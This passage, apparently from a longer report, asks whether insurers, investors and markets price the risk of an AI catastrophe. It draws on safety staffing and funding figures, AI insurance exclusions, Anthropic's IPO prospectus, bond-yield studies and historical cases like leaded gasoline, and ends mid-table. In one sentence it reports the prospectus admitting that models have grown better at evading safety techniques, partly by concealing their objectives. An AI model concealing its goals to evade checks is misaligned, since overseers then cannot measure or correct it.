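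OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI do not publish figures for their safety staff. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London research firm, to count them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a reprint of her column, reports that Glass.ai found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and its count included temporary fellows and outsiders who hunt for software flaws.

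OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic, which Glass.ai credited with 119 safety staff, said safety was part of all its key teams' work. This is a reasonable objection, since an engineer who spends half her time making a model harder to misuse may not have "safety" in her job title. But Glass.ai also used a broad definition of safety work that included preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. A count limited to catastrophic risks could be considerably smaller.

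Charitable funding is easier to track. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, lists the main funders of AI safety. Their funding totals about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some money is counted twice when one fund gives it to another, and the 2026 total includes $1 billion that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has set aside for catastrophic risks of all kinds. The list leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

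Stanford's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, more than 400 times the charitable total for 2025. This gap is weak evidence of complacency, because much of the investment pays for chips and data centers, and safety research may need far fewer of both. It matters more whether additional money would reduce the danger, and there are some signs that good projects go unfunded. Manifund says that grantmaking.ai, a small program it houses, received 581 applications in its first round. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the program had only $1 million to give and funded 33.

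Charitable funding also depends heavily on a few people. Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying for almost half of the 2026 main round of another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is much better than having no funding, but it lets other potential donors say, truthfully, that somebody is paying, and much of the funding could disappear if one couple changed their minds.

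### Who should be responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey that asked 272 experts who is responsible for addressing AI risks. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. For each of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, the experts rated how vulnerable various groups were and how responsible each group was for addressing it, on scales from 1 to 5. Responsibility meant a mixture of duty, ability to help and contribution to the harm.

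The experts assigned the most responsibility, typically 4 or 5, to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave AI users and the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility, but rated them the most vulnerable, at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. One expert wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

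Experts therefore largely agree with ordinary people who think that AI safety is somebody else's job, but those responsible may not be doing it. Saeri and colleagues note that in aviation and medicine, too, the public faces most of the danger while engineers, manufacturers and regulators bear most of the responsibility. In those fields, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability push those responsible to protect everyone else. Airline passengers, for example, can trust mechanics partly because someone checks the mechanics' work. The researchers consider such arrangements new or missing for AI.

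The experts also judged that a larger response would help. They put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 21.5% if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and at 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less than most people have in mind when they talk about AI disasters. The survey did not specify any safeguards, so the experts may have imagined different ones. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but the experts expected such efforts to reduce the severity of all 24 risks.

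Naming two responsible groups also lets each wait for the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares think policymakers and companies already do this. The public can't safely assume that specialists inside the companies have the problem under control either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

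## Whether insurers and investors price an AI catastrophe

Insurers and investors lose money when they misjudge a danger, so their prices could be better evidence than polls of how seriously people take AI risk. If they expected a catastrophe, presumably insurers would charge more or refuse cover, shares in AI companies would sell cheaply, and lenders would want more interest on loans lasting decades. In 2026 insurers did begin to refuse cover. But investors competed to buy shares in Anthropic, and between 2022 and 2025 lenders accepted slightly less interest around the release of new AI models.

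### What insurers will cover

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that it might be unable to insure some AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all." According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, insurers went through something similar with hacking. They found that their old policies might cover it by accident, added exclusions, and eventually sold separate cover.

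Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Insurers drafted the standard policies before AI mattered, so the wording usually neither explicitly covers nor excludes harm from AI, which the industry calls silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk in insurers' policies is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Insurers may therefore owe money for a risk they never charged for.

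In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The National Law Review describes three. One removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation caused by generative AI. A second removes coverage only for harms such as defamation, and a third applies to injuries and damage from products a business has sold or work it has finished. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use the exclusions. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's forms automatically, so having the option doesn't mean it intends to use it. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

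In a letter to leading insurers, the head of brokerage at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called excluding AI from coverage a "backward step" that would lead to more disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on the exclusion.

A few insurers sell small amounts of cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, will cover errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers that specialize in AI think the largest AI companies may be building up liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." These insurers have a reason to make the gap sound large because they sell AI cover, but $50 million would be only 0.5% of a $10 billion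 liability. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was 30 times Munich Re's limit.

AI risk is hard to insure partly because many businesses rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the customers use one model, and a single fault affects them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of owing $1 billion at once. It could then go bankrupt even if its premiums covered its average losses.

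Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen. He thinks insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and modest losses. He considers risks much harder to insure when they hit many organizations at once, have no clear culprit, or involve extreme events with little history. An AI catastrophe could have all of these features.

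### Refusal as discipline

An insurer's refusal to cover people restrains them only if they need the policy. Banks won't lend money for a house that nobody will insure against fire, so a refusal can stop the sale. American law doesn't require AI companies to insure against catastrophe before they release a model, though Weil would like it to. Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), enough to pay its copyright settlement about 150 times over. It can and does operate without insurance for its worst risks.

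Exclusions put more pressure on the businesses that use AI. Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to write instructions for patients, but its insurer excludes AI. The clinic would have to pay a $2 million claim itself, so it might wait, keep a nurse checking every page, or ask the developer to accept the cost. Anthropic disclosed that it has some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Ordinary losses can therefore return to the developer, which is a useful form of market discipline, but it does much less for outsiders, such as the victims of an epidemic.

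Insurers can restrain companies more directly when they do sell a policy. They often test an AI system in simulations before insuring it, much as boiler insurers once inspected boilers, and they can make safeguards a condition of cover. Even a small policy shows customers that an outsider has examined the system. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, suggested using insurance to strengthen the voluntary safety accord of September 2026. An insurer might in some circumstances deny personal liability cover to executives who had received an internal report of a safety problem. This would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage people from writing reports.

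When insurers refuse to cover AI, that is weak evidence that they expect a catastrophe. The recent exclusions apply broadly to generative AI, and insurers have plenty of smaller worries, such as lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. Insurers would avoid a risk they couldn't measure even if they thought extinction impossible, and expecting extinction would give them no financial reason to refuse cover, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

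The Journal reported that some industry officials, whom it did not name, have asked the federal government for a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can. The backstop's effect on safety would depend on its price. A risk-based fee like Trout's would give developers a reason to be careful, while a free guarantee would leave taxpayers with the loss and, if it changed developers' behavior at all, make them less careful.

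### Anthropic's prospectus and listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed for an initial public offering. Before first selling shares to the public, American companies must publish a prospectus that describes what could go wrong. Anthropic's is 335 pages long, with 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

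Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also said that the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophe. According to the same article, Anthropic admitted that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may therefore become worse at measuring whether they do what people want.

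It is unclear how much the AI risk warning in Anthropic's S-1 reveals about what the company believes. Prospectuses normally include long lists of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News. Disclosing a danger also protects a company, since shareholders can't easily claim later that the company hid it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that the warning is brief, names nobody who would be responsible, and makes the danger sound smaller than the company thinks it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more informative than the warning's "could".

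The warning did not deter buyers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next evening the company sold 980 million at $83, for a record total of $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) also reports. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.27 trillion. About half of the institutions that asked for shares got none.

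Investors lowered their estimates of the company's value that autumn, but apparently for ordinary reasons. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought a fair valuation might be as high as $2 trillion. Their estimates fell to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. The prospectus also appeared in October, so the warning may have had some effect too.

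Shareholders would have little power to make Anthropic more careful even if they wanted to. The founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will elect most of the directors. Investors could still sell, but a lower share price would hurt Anthropic less than usual, because the company has indicated that it probably won't need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future.

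### Why a share price cannot register extinction

Investors who believed Amodei's estimate would not necessarily have paid 10% to 25% less for his company, because they have to keep their money somewhere and human extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

Suppose that, if humanity survives, a share will be worth $200 in ten years and a government bond will pay $100. Suppose also that investors who are sure to be alive would pay 80 cents today for a dollar in ten years, and so $160 for the share and $80 for the bond. If they think there is some chance that nobody will be around to collect, they will pay less for both, by the same proportion.

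| Chance that humanity survives | Price of the share | Price of the bond | Bonds that one share would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $160 | $80 | 2 |
| 90% | $144 | $72 | 2 |
| 75% | $120 | $60 | 2 |

An investor choosing between the two would make the same choice in every row. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, state the general rule. Let M be what a dollar at some future date is worth to an investor today. After extinction M is zero, since no human investor cares about payments that arrive when everyone is dead. If one asset will pay Y at that date and another will pay Z, the ratio of their prices is:

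E[M × Y] / E[M × Z] = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Z | M > 0]

E means the average over all possible outcomes, and the right-hand side averages only over futures in which money still matters. The chance of extinction cancels out. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds "perform identically" if the company kills everyone.

Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can't profit from that belief by betting against Anthropic. An investor who expects a share to fall can borrow it, sell it, and hope to buy it back later for less, but if the share becomes worthless because humanity has died out, the investor won't be alive to collect the profit. A fund manager deciding how to split money between shares and bonds has no professional reason even to form an opinion about extinction, because the answer wouldn't change the decision.

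Fear of a survivable catastrophe, by contrast, should lower an AI company's share price. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed a million people and ruined the company responsible, its shareholders would lose everything while bondholders elsewhere still collected interest. But the effect on the price could be small. If a share pays $4 a year, the payment grows steadily, and investors want a return four percentage points above that growth rate, they will pay $4 / 0.04 = $100. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of ruin raises the 4% to 4.1% and lowers the price to about $97.60, a drop of 2.4%. Anthropic's shares fell more than five times as far between the opening and the close of their first day. And because a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for, even a perfectly informed price would reflect only what its owners stood to lose.

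### What interest rates could reveal

In the table of shares and bonds, the price of each asset falls as survival becomes less likely. A lower price today for the same payment in ten years means a higher interest rate, so fear of extinction should raise interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a paper they first posted in January 2023 and have since revised.

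Interest rates depend partly on how people choose between spending and saving. Suppose a woman's spending will grow by 2% next year. Economists often assume log utility, meaning that the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to how much she already spends. An extra dollar next year is therefore worth 1/1.02, or about 98%, as much to her as one this year. Impatience might lower that by another 1%. She will lend a dollar only if the interest makes up for both. If she also thinks there is a 2% chance that humanity will die out before she is repaid, the value falls by another 2%, and she will require more interest.

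| | No fear of extinction | 2% yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of being richer next year | × 0.980 | × 0.980 |
| Effect of impatience | × 0.990 | × 0.990 |
| Effect of possible extinction | × 1 | × 0.980 |
| Value today of a dollar next year | $0.971 | $0.951 |
| Interest she needs | 3.0% | 5.1% |

Adding 1% for impatience, 2% for growth and 2% for extinction risk gives a real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, of about 5%. Hopes for AI should raise rates too. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year, they would expect to be much richer, see less reason to save, and want a return of about 11%, made up of 1% for impatience and 10% for growth. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither rapid growth nor extinction from AI.

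Investors who think bond prices understate the risk of human extinction have a way to profit before it happens. At 3% interest, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years sells for about $41. If other investors came to fear a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would rise to 5% and the price would fall to about $23. Someone who had sold borrowed bonds at $41 could then buy them back and keep the $18 difference. Bonds therefore give investors a reason to think about extinction that shares don't, but only if they expect other people to become frightened before it happens.

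The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI causes a disaster that halves everyone's spending. An extra dollar would be worth twice as much to a survivor, and a safe bond would still pay it. The average value of next year's dollar would rise by 2%, and the interest rate would fall from 3% to about 1%. If investors put the chances of extinction and of the survivable disaster at 2% each, the two effects would cancel and the rate would stay at 3%, so a normal interest rate does not rule out serious fear of AI among investors.

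### What happened when new models came out

In a paper revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors react to AI news. For 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, they looked at yields, the interest rates that investors accept on American government bonds. If investors had become more afraid of extinction or more hopeful about growth, yields should have risen.

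Bond yields fell around the 30 AI model release dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds. The drop began up to three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside experts often get to try models early, and lasted about six weeks after it.

Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and checked how often bonds moved as much around those dates as around the releases. For the 15 trading days on either side, this happened about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. For 30 days on either side, it happened about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

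The result is clearer when good news about AI progress is separated from bad. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell substantially only around the first group. Random dates showed a fall that large about 0.7% of the time for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. Leaving out any one, two or three releases did not reverse the pattern, though leaving out some combinations made it too weak to distinguish from chance. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved much differently around releases than at other times.

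Thirty dates is a small sample, and more than half of them fell in 2025, often within weeks of each other. Still, investors seem to have treated AI progress as news about the whole economy.

### What the fall in yields could mean

Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the simplest economic model is taken literally, the average release lowered either the growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means extinction, or an economy so rich that money stops mattering. The two figures are alternative explanations of the same change in interest rates. The growth figure is half the other because the model assumes that an extra dollar loses value twice as fast with rising wealth as log utility implies, so a change in expected growth moves interest rates by twice its size.

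Both readings are hard to believe when the effects are added up across 30 releases. Either expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, most of the 2% in the earlier example, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. For the second to be possible, investors must have thought that chance was at least 2.93% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Andrews and Farboodi call the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

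A change in the chance of extinction cannot fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. Ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that chance should move both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds with nine or more years to run gained value relative to the protected ones. Investors may have come to expect less inflation in the long run.

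Other economists have proposed explanations in which AI lowers interest rates without making anyone gloomier about growth:

- Caleb Maresca suggests that AI moves wealth toward people who own shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer even while the economy grows, so they save more.
- Ricardo Caballero points out that the rich save a larger part of their income. If AI makes them richer, more money goes looking for a safe place.
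- Howard Kung and colleagues think that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this.
- Andrew Chen discusses rare disasters that investors survive. As in the example of halved spending, fear of one would make safe bonds more valuable.

Chen's explanation matters most here because it would make the fall in yields a sign of fear. The data can't confirm it or rule out Maresca's or Caballero's explanations. They make it unlikely that new models mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, since that would have pushed yields up. They are also evidence against the common prediction that companies borrowing to invest in AI would push rates up, at least as the strongest effect of these releases.

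### What fear of a catastrophe would look like

Bond and share prices together could distinguish these possibilities better than either alone. The patterns below follow from the reasoning about ratios and interest rates, and leave out complications such as inflation.

| What investors come to expect | Price of long-term bonds | Price of most shares, compared with bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster growth | Falls | Rises |
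| Extinction | Falls | Stays the same |
| A catastrophe with survivors | Rises | Falls |

Fear of extinction would also affect inflation-protected bonds in every country, but not bonds that come due before the danger begins. Alarming events, such as the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, would be the best occasions to look for this effect, because a model release brings good and bad news at once. Andrews and Farboodi's dates end in December 2025, before those disclosures.

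Amodei's 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, if it applied to the next ten years, would amount to between 1% and 3% a year. If investors widely believed this, real interest rates would rise by about that many percentage points, which would be hard to miss. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would still mean an average of 8 million deaths a year, but it would raise rates by only 0.1 points. Bond yields often move that much for unrelated reasons, so investors could believe in such a danger and act on that belief without a detectable effect on bond prices.

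## Past dangers that markets were trusted to correct

What insurers and investors charge today is weak evidence of whether markets would prevent an AI catastrophe. Past dangers that people relied on markets to correct provide another kind of evidence, because the outcomes are known. American insurers sent inspectors to check steam boilers, which eventually became much safer. Oil companies sold leaded gasoline for decades while it poisoned children. In the 2000s, banks lost vast sums on mortgages despite having strong reasons to protect their own money.

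Three cases can't show how often markets succeed, especially since historians write more about disasters than about faults that companies quietly fixed. But the cases help explain why pressure from customers, insurers and investors works against some dangers and not others.

### Steam boilers

A steam boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel, which can burst if the metal is weak or the pressure too high. According to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, an insurer's account of its own origins, a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days during the 1850s. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. Most people dismissed explosions as acts of God, and factory owners assumed they would lose a worker or two now and then.

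In 1866 a group of engineers and businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, which both insured and inspected boilers. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), a reprint of a Scientific American item. Whenever an owner repaired a dangerous defect, the company was less likely to pay a claim.

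A company that insured thousands of boilers would see enough failures to work out which cracks were dangerous. Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), one such insurer, claims that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers.

Workers benefited even though they had not bought the insurance. An explosion that killed workers usually wrecked the owner's property too, so an insurer that cared only about the property still had a reason to prevent it.

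It is harder to say how many explosions the insurers prevented. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) quotes the Hartford company as saying that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. But one good month is weak evidence, and owners who paid for inspections were probably already more careful than most.

Nationally, boiler explosions became more common. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to the Hartford company's records as given in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. That was almost twice the 1850s rate of one explosion every four days, or about 91 a year, even though the company had been inspecting boilers for 14 years. Inspection could still have made individual boilers much safer, since the country had many more boilers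 by 1880 and the company did not insure all of them.

In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 150. The disaster led to strict safety laws and a national code for operating boilers. In 1911 Congress passed a boiler inspection law for railroads. Official inspection could also fail. In December 1910 a boiler with a faulty pressure gauge killed 17 people at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, although a state inspector had approved it for use that year.

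Boiler explosions are now rare, and the credit belongs to insurance, engineering standards and law together, not to the market alone. Insurers were inspecting boilers decades before the Brockton disaster, and they gave owners a financial reason to make repairs. But almost 40 years of insurance had not been enough to prevent that disaster, and only a law could reach owners who didn't want a policy.

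### Leaded gasoline

Early car engines knocked when their fuel burned too fast, which kept engineers from building more efficient ones. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking. The historian Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that the lead cost only a penny a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated that GM could make about $36 million a year from it.

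Lead was already a well-known poison, and scientists at several universities warned GM about the additive. One who had worked with the additive for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger in 1922, Midgley replied that the company had seriously considered the danger but had collected no experimental data. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

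The companies were also in a hurry. A DuPont executive wrote in 1923 that "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition." Workers had to open the reaction vessels between batches and push half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began snatching at imaginary insects and became violent. Kovarik puts the deaths there at five in one passage and seven in another. Others had died at GM and DuPont plants. Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the injuries on workers who ignored instructions. New Jersey closed the plant, and the state, New York City and Philadelphia banned sales of leaded gasoline.

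The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on the additive in May 1925. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records his explanation that no federal law let his service control shipments of the additive, even if it proved harmful. The service had also lacked the money for its own study, so the Bureau of Mines did one. According to Kovarik, the bureau's contract let GM control the results and when they would be released. Because of assurances he had received, Cumming was still "quite certain" that police powers would not be needed if the additive turned out to be dangerous. He presumably expected the companies to stop selling it voluntarily.

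The companies behind leaded gasoline argued that nothing else would do the job. A Standard Oil official compared the additive to "a gift from heaven". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, thought there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline. In private, GM and Standard Oil officials often discussed alternatives, including alcohol, and Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. Not all historians have accepted Kovarik's view that lead was unnecessary, but *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) also describes how officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the danger.

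After the conference, Cumming appointed a committee of experts and asked for its findings by January 1 if possible, according to *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). The committee had evidence from garage and filling station workers, some of whom had slightly damaged blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. It also had a test from the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. The test suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine, but the engine had run for only 1,000 hours, and Kovarik argues that lead stopped building up after that. The committee found no good reason for a ban, but it warned that wider use might be more dangerous and that research must continue.

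For the next 40 years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He taught that lead occurred naturally in the body and did no harm below a certain level, which for children he put at 60 micrograms per deciliter (a tenth of a liter) of blood. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level. Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job, because people with ties to the oil industry sat on his university's board of visitors.

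Even drivers who knew about the danger would have had little reason to stop buying leaded gasoline. Suppose a city has 100,000 drivers, and cleaner fuel would cost each of them an extra $20 a year. If they all switched, every family would gain $200 a year from having healthier children. A driver who switched alone would pay $20 to remove one hundred-thousandth of the lead, a benefit worth a fifth of a cent to her own family. Other families would get nearly all the benefit. An oil company that removed the lead would have had to ask its customers to accept that loss, and no parent could have shown in court which company's lead had harmed a child.

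Kovarik concludes that the companies improved conditions in their plants but overlooked the danger to the public. We would expect this if markets and courts respond mainly to harm that people can trace. A worker's death could be traced to an employer, but a child who did slightly worse at school had no diagnosis and no one to sue.

A law aimed at other pollutants did much to end leaded gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three kinds of exhaust emissions by 90%. GM, which had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, preferred to do this with catalytic converters, and lead ruins them. New cars therefore needed unleaded fuel from the mid-1970s. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce lead. The Ethyl Corporation sued and won at first, but in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA did not need proof of actual harm to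 act. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Congress's final ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 73 years after sales began.

According to Kovarik's figures, the average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Health authorities had by then lowered the threshold for childhood lead poisoning to 10, so the mid-1970s average would have counted as poisoning. Removing lead from paint and food cans probably explains some of the improvement, but lead levels also fell in many other countries when they gave up leaded gasoline.

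### The 2008 financial crisis

Sellers of leaded gasoline mostly harmed other people's children, so it is not surprising that they kept selling it. The 2008 financial crisis is harder for believers in market correction to explain, because many of the banks that took the risks lost their own money.

Alan Greenspan, who led America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, from 1987 to 2006, believed that firms would generally protect themselves. Kohn (2005), then a Federal Reserve governor, summarized this "Greenspan doctrine" in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. It held that firms' efforts to guard against losses were "generally quite effective" and that government rules could weaken those efforts by making people careless. Kohn accepted that markets sometimes swing between complacency and gloom.

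He was replying to Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that investment managers had good reasons to take tail risks and hide them. Suppose a fund manager guarantees $100 million of bonds for a fee of $1 million a year, and the bonds have a 2% chance each year of becoming worthless. On average the fund will pay out $2 million a year, twice what it earns. But the manager has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a loss, and can collect bonuses the whole time for profits that seem risk-free.

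Rajan also thought managers had a reason to copy each other, because one who fails along with everyone else can blame the crash and find another job. Investors might not restrain them either, because when a manager's short-term success attracts new money, the fund's costs are spread more widely and existing investors benefit. Rajan warned that these trends might raise the chance of "a catastrophic meltdown", though he thought the chance would still be small. He suggested requiring managers to keep some of their pay, perhaps 10%, in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

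Rajan's audience was not persuaded. Kohn replied that most managers worked for institutions that planned to be in business for a long time and would not want to endanger their reputations. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's basic premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided", according to the discussion published by the Kansas City Fed (2005), which hosted the event. Some evidence supported Kohn, since the economy had come through large falls in share prices and a wave of defaults between 2001 and 2003 without a collapse in lending. Rajan doubted that those shocks had tested the right parts of the system, and it turned out that a crisis in lending could do more damage than a crash in share prices.

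By then the mortgage business had changed in the way that worried him. Through a process called securitization, a lender could sell a home loan to a bank, which would combine it with thousands of others and sell investors a claim on the monthly payments. Greenspan (2008), in *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*, told Congress that many lenders and securitizers thought they could sell the loans so quickly that their own shareholders' money would not be at risk. They therefore had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Investors relied on credit rating agencies, whose ratings were far too optimistic, and on statistical models that mostly used data from two good decades. While house prices kept rising, few borrowers defaulted, so the loans looked safe.

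According to Rajan, bankers were already being asked in 2005, "Do you know where your risks are held?" Many did not know in 2008. Some people passed on a danger that they didn't care about, but selling risk can't fully explain the crisis. If the banks had sold all of it, only the buyers would have lost money. Several large banks failed or needed rescuing because they had kept or guaranteed mortgage securities that they wrongly believed were safe.

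Greenspan testified on October 23, 2008, that people like him, who had trusted lenders to protect their shareholders, were in "shocked disbelief". CBS News' *Greenspan* reports that he admitted finding "a flaw in the model" he had used to understand the world. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he was shocked because he had seen considerable evidence for 40 years or more that the model worked exceptionally well. But 40 calm years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. According to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing, Greenspan also said he had not predicted a large fall in house prices because there had never been one.

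Others think the government had already weakened the discipline Greenspan was relying on. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had created to support the mortgage market, could borrow cheaply because investors expected the government to rescue them. Some critics also blame government targets that pushed the two companies to finance more loans to poorer buyers. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, and Christopher Cox, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission, both told the committee that they had supported a stronger regulator for the companies. The House passed a bill in 2005, but the Senate never voted on it, and the government had to rescue the companies in 2008. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, rejected the claim that the companies had started the crisis, calling it political and not factual.

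The rival account explains well why investors who lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac asked few questions. It does less to explain why banks, hedge funds and pension funds around the world bought the subprime securities that Greenspan put at the center of the crisis, which came with no such promise. Both accounts could be partly right.

The market did eventually correct itself. Greenspan noted that subprime lending had virtually disappeared and told the committee that markets had already punished the people responsible. Representative Dennis Kucinich replied that his constituents were the ones being punished, because they were losing their homes.

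### How AI compares

The three cases differ in whether people could trace the harm, how often they could observe it, and how large the losses were compared with what the people responsible could pay.

| Danger | Could people trace the harm? | How often did it happen? | How large was the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | Yes, to one boiler and its owner | 170 times in the US in 1880 | An average of 1.5 deaths and 3 injuries |
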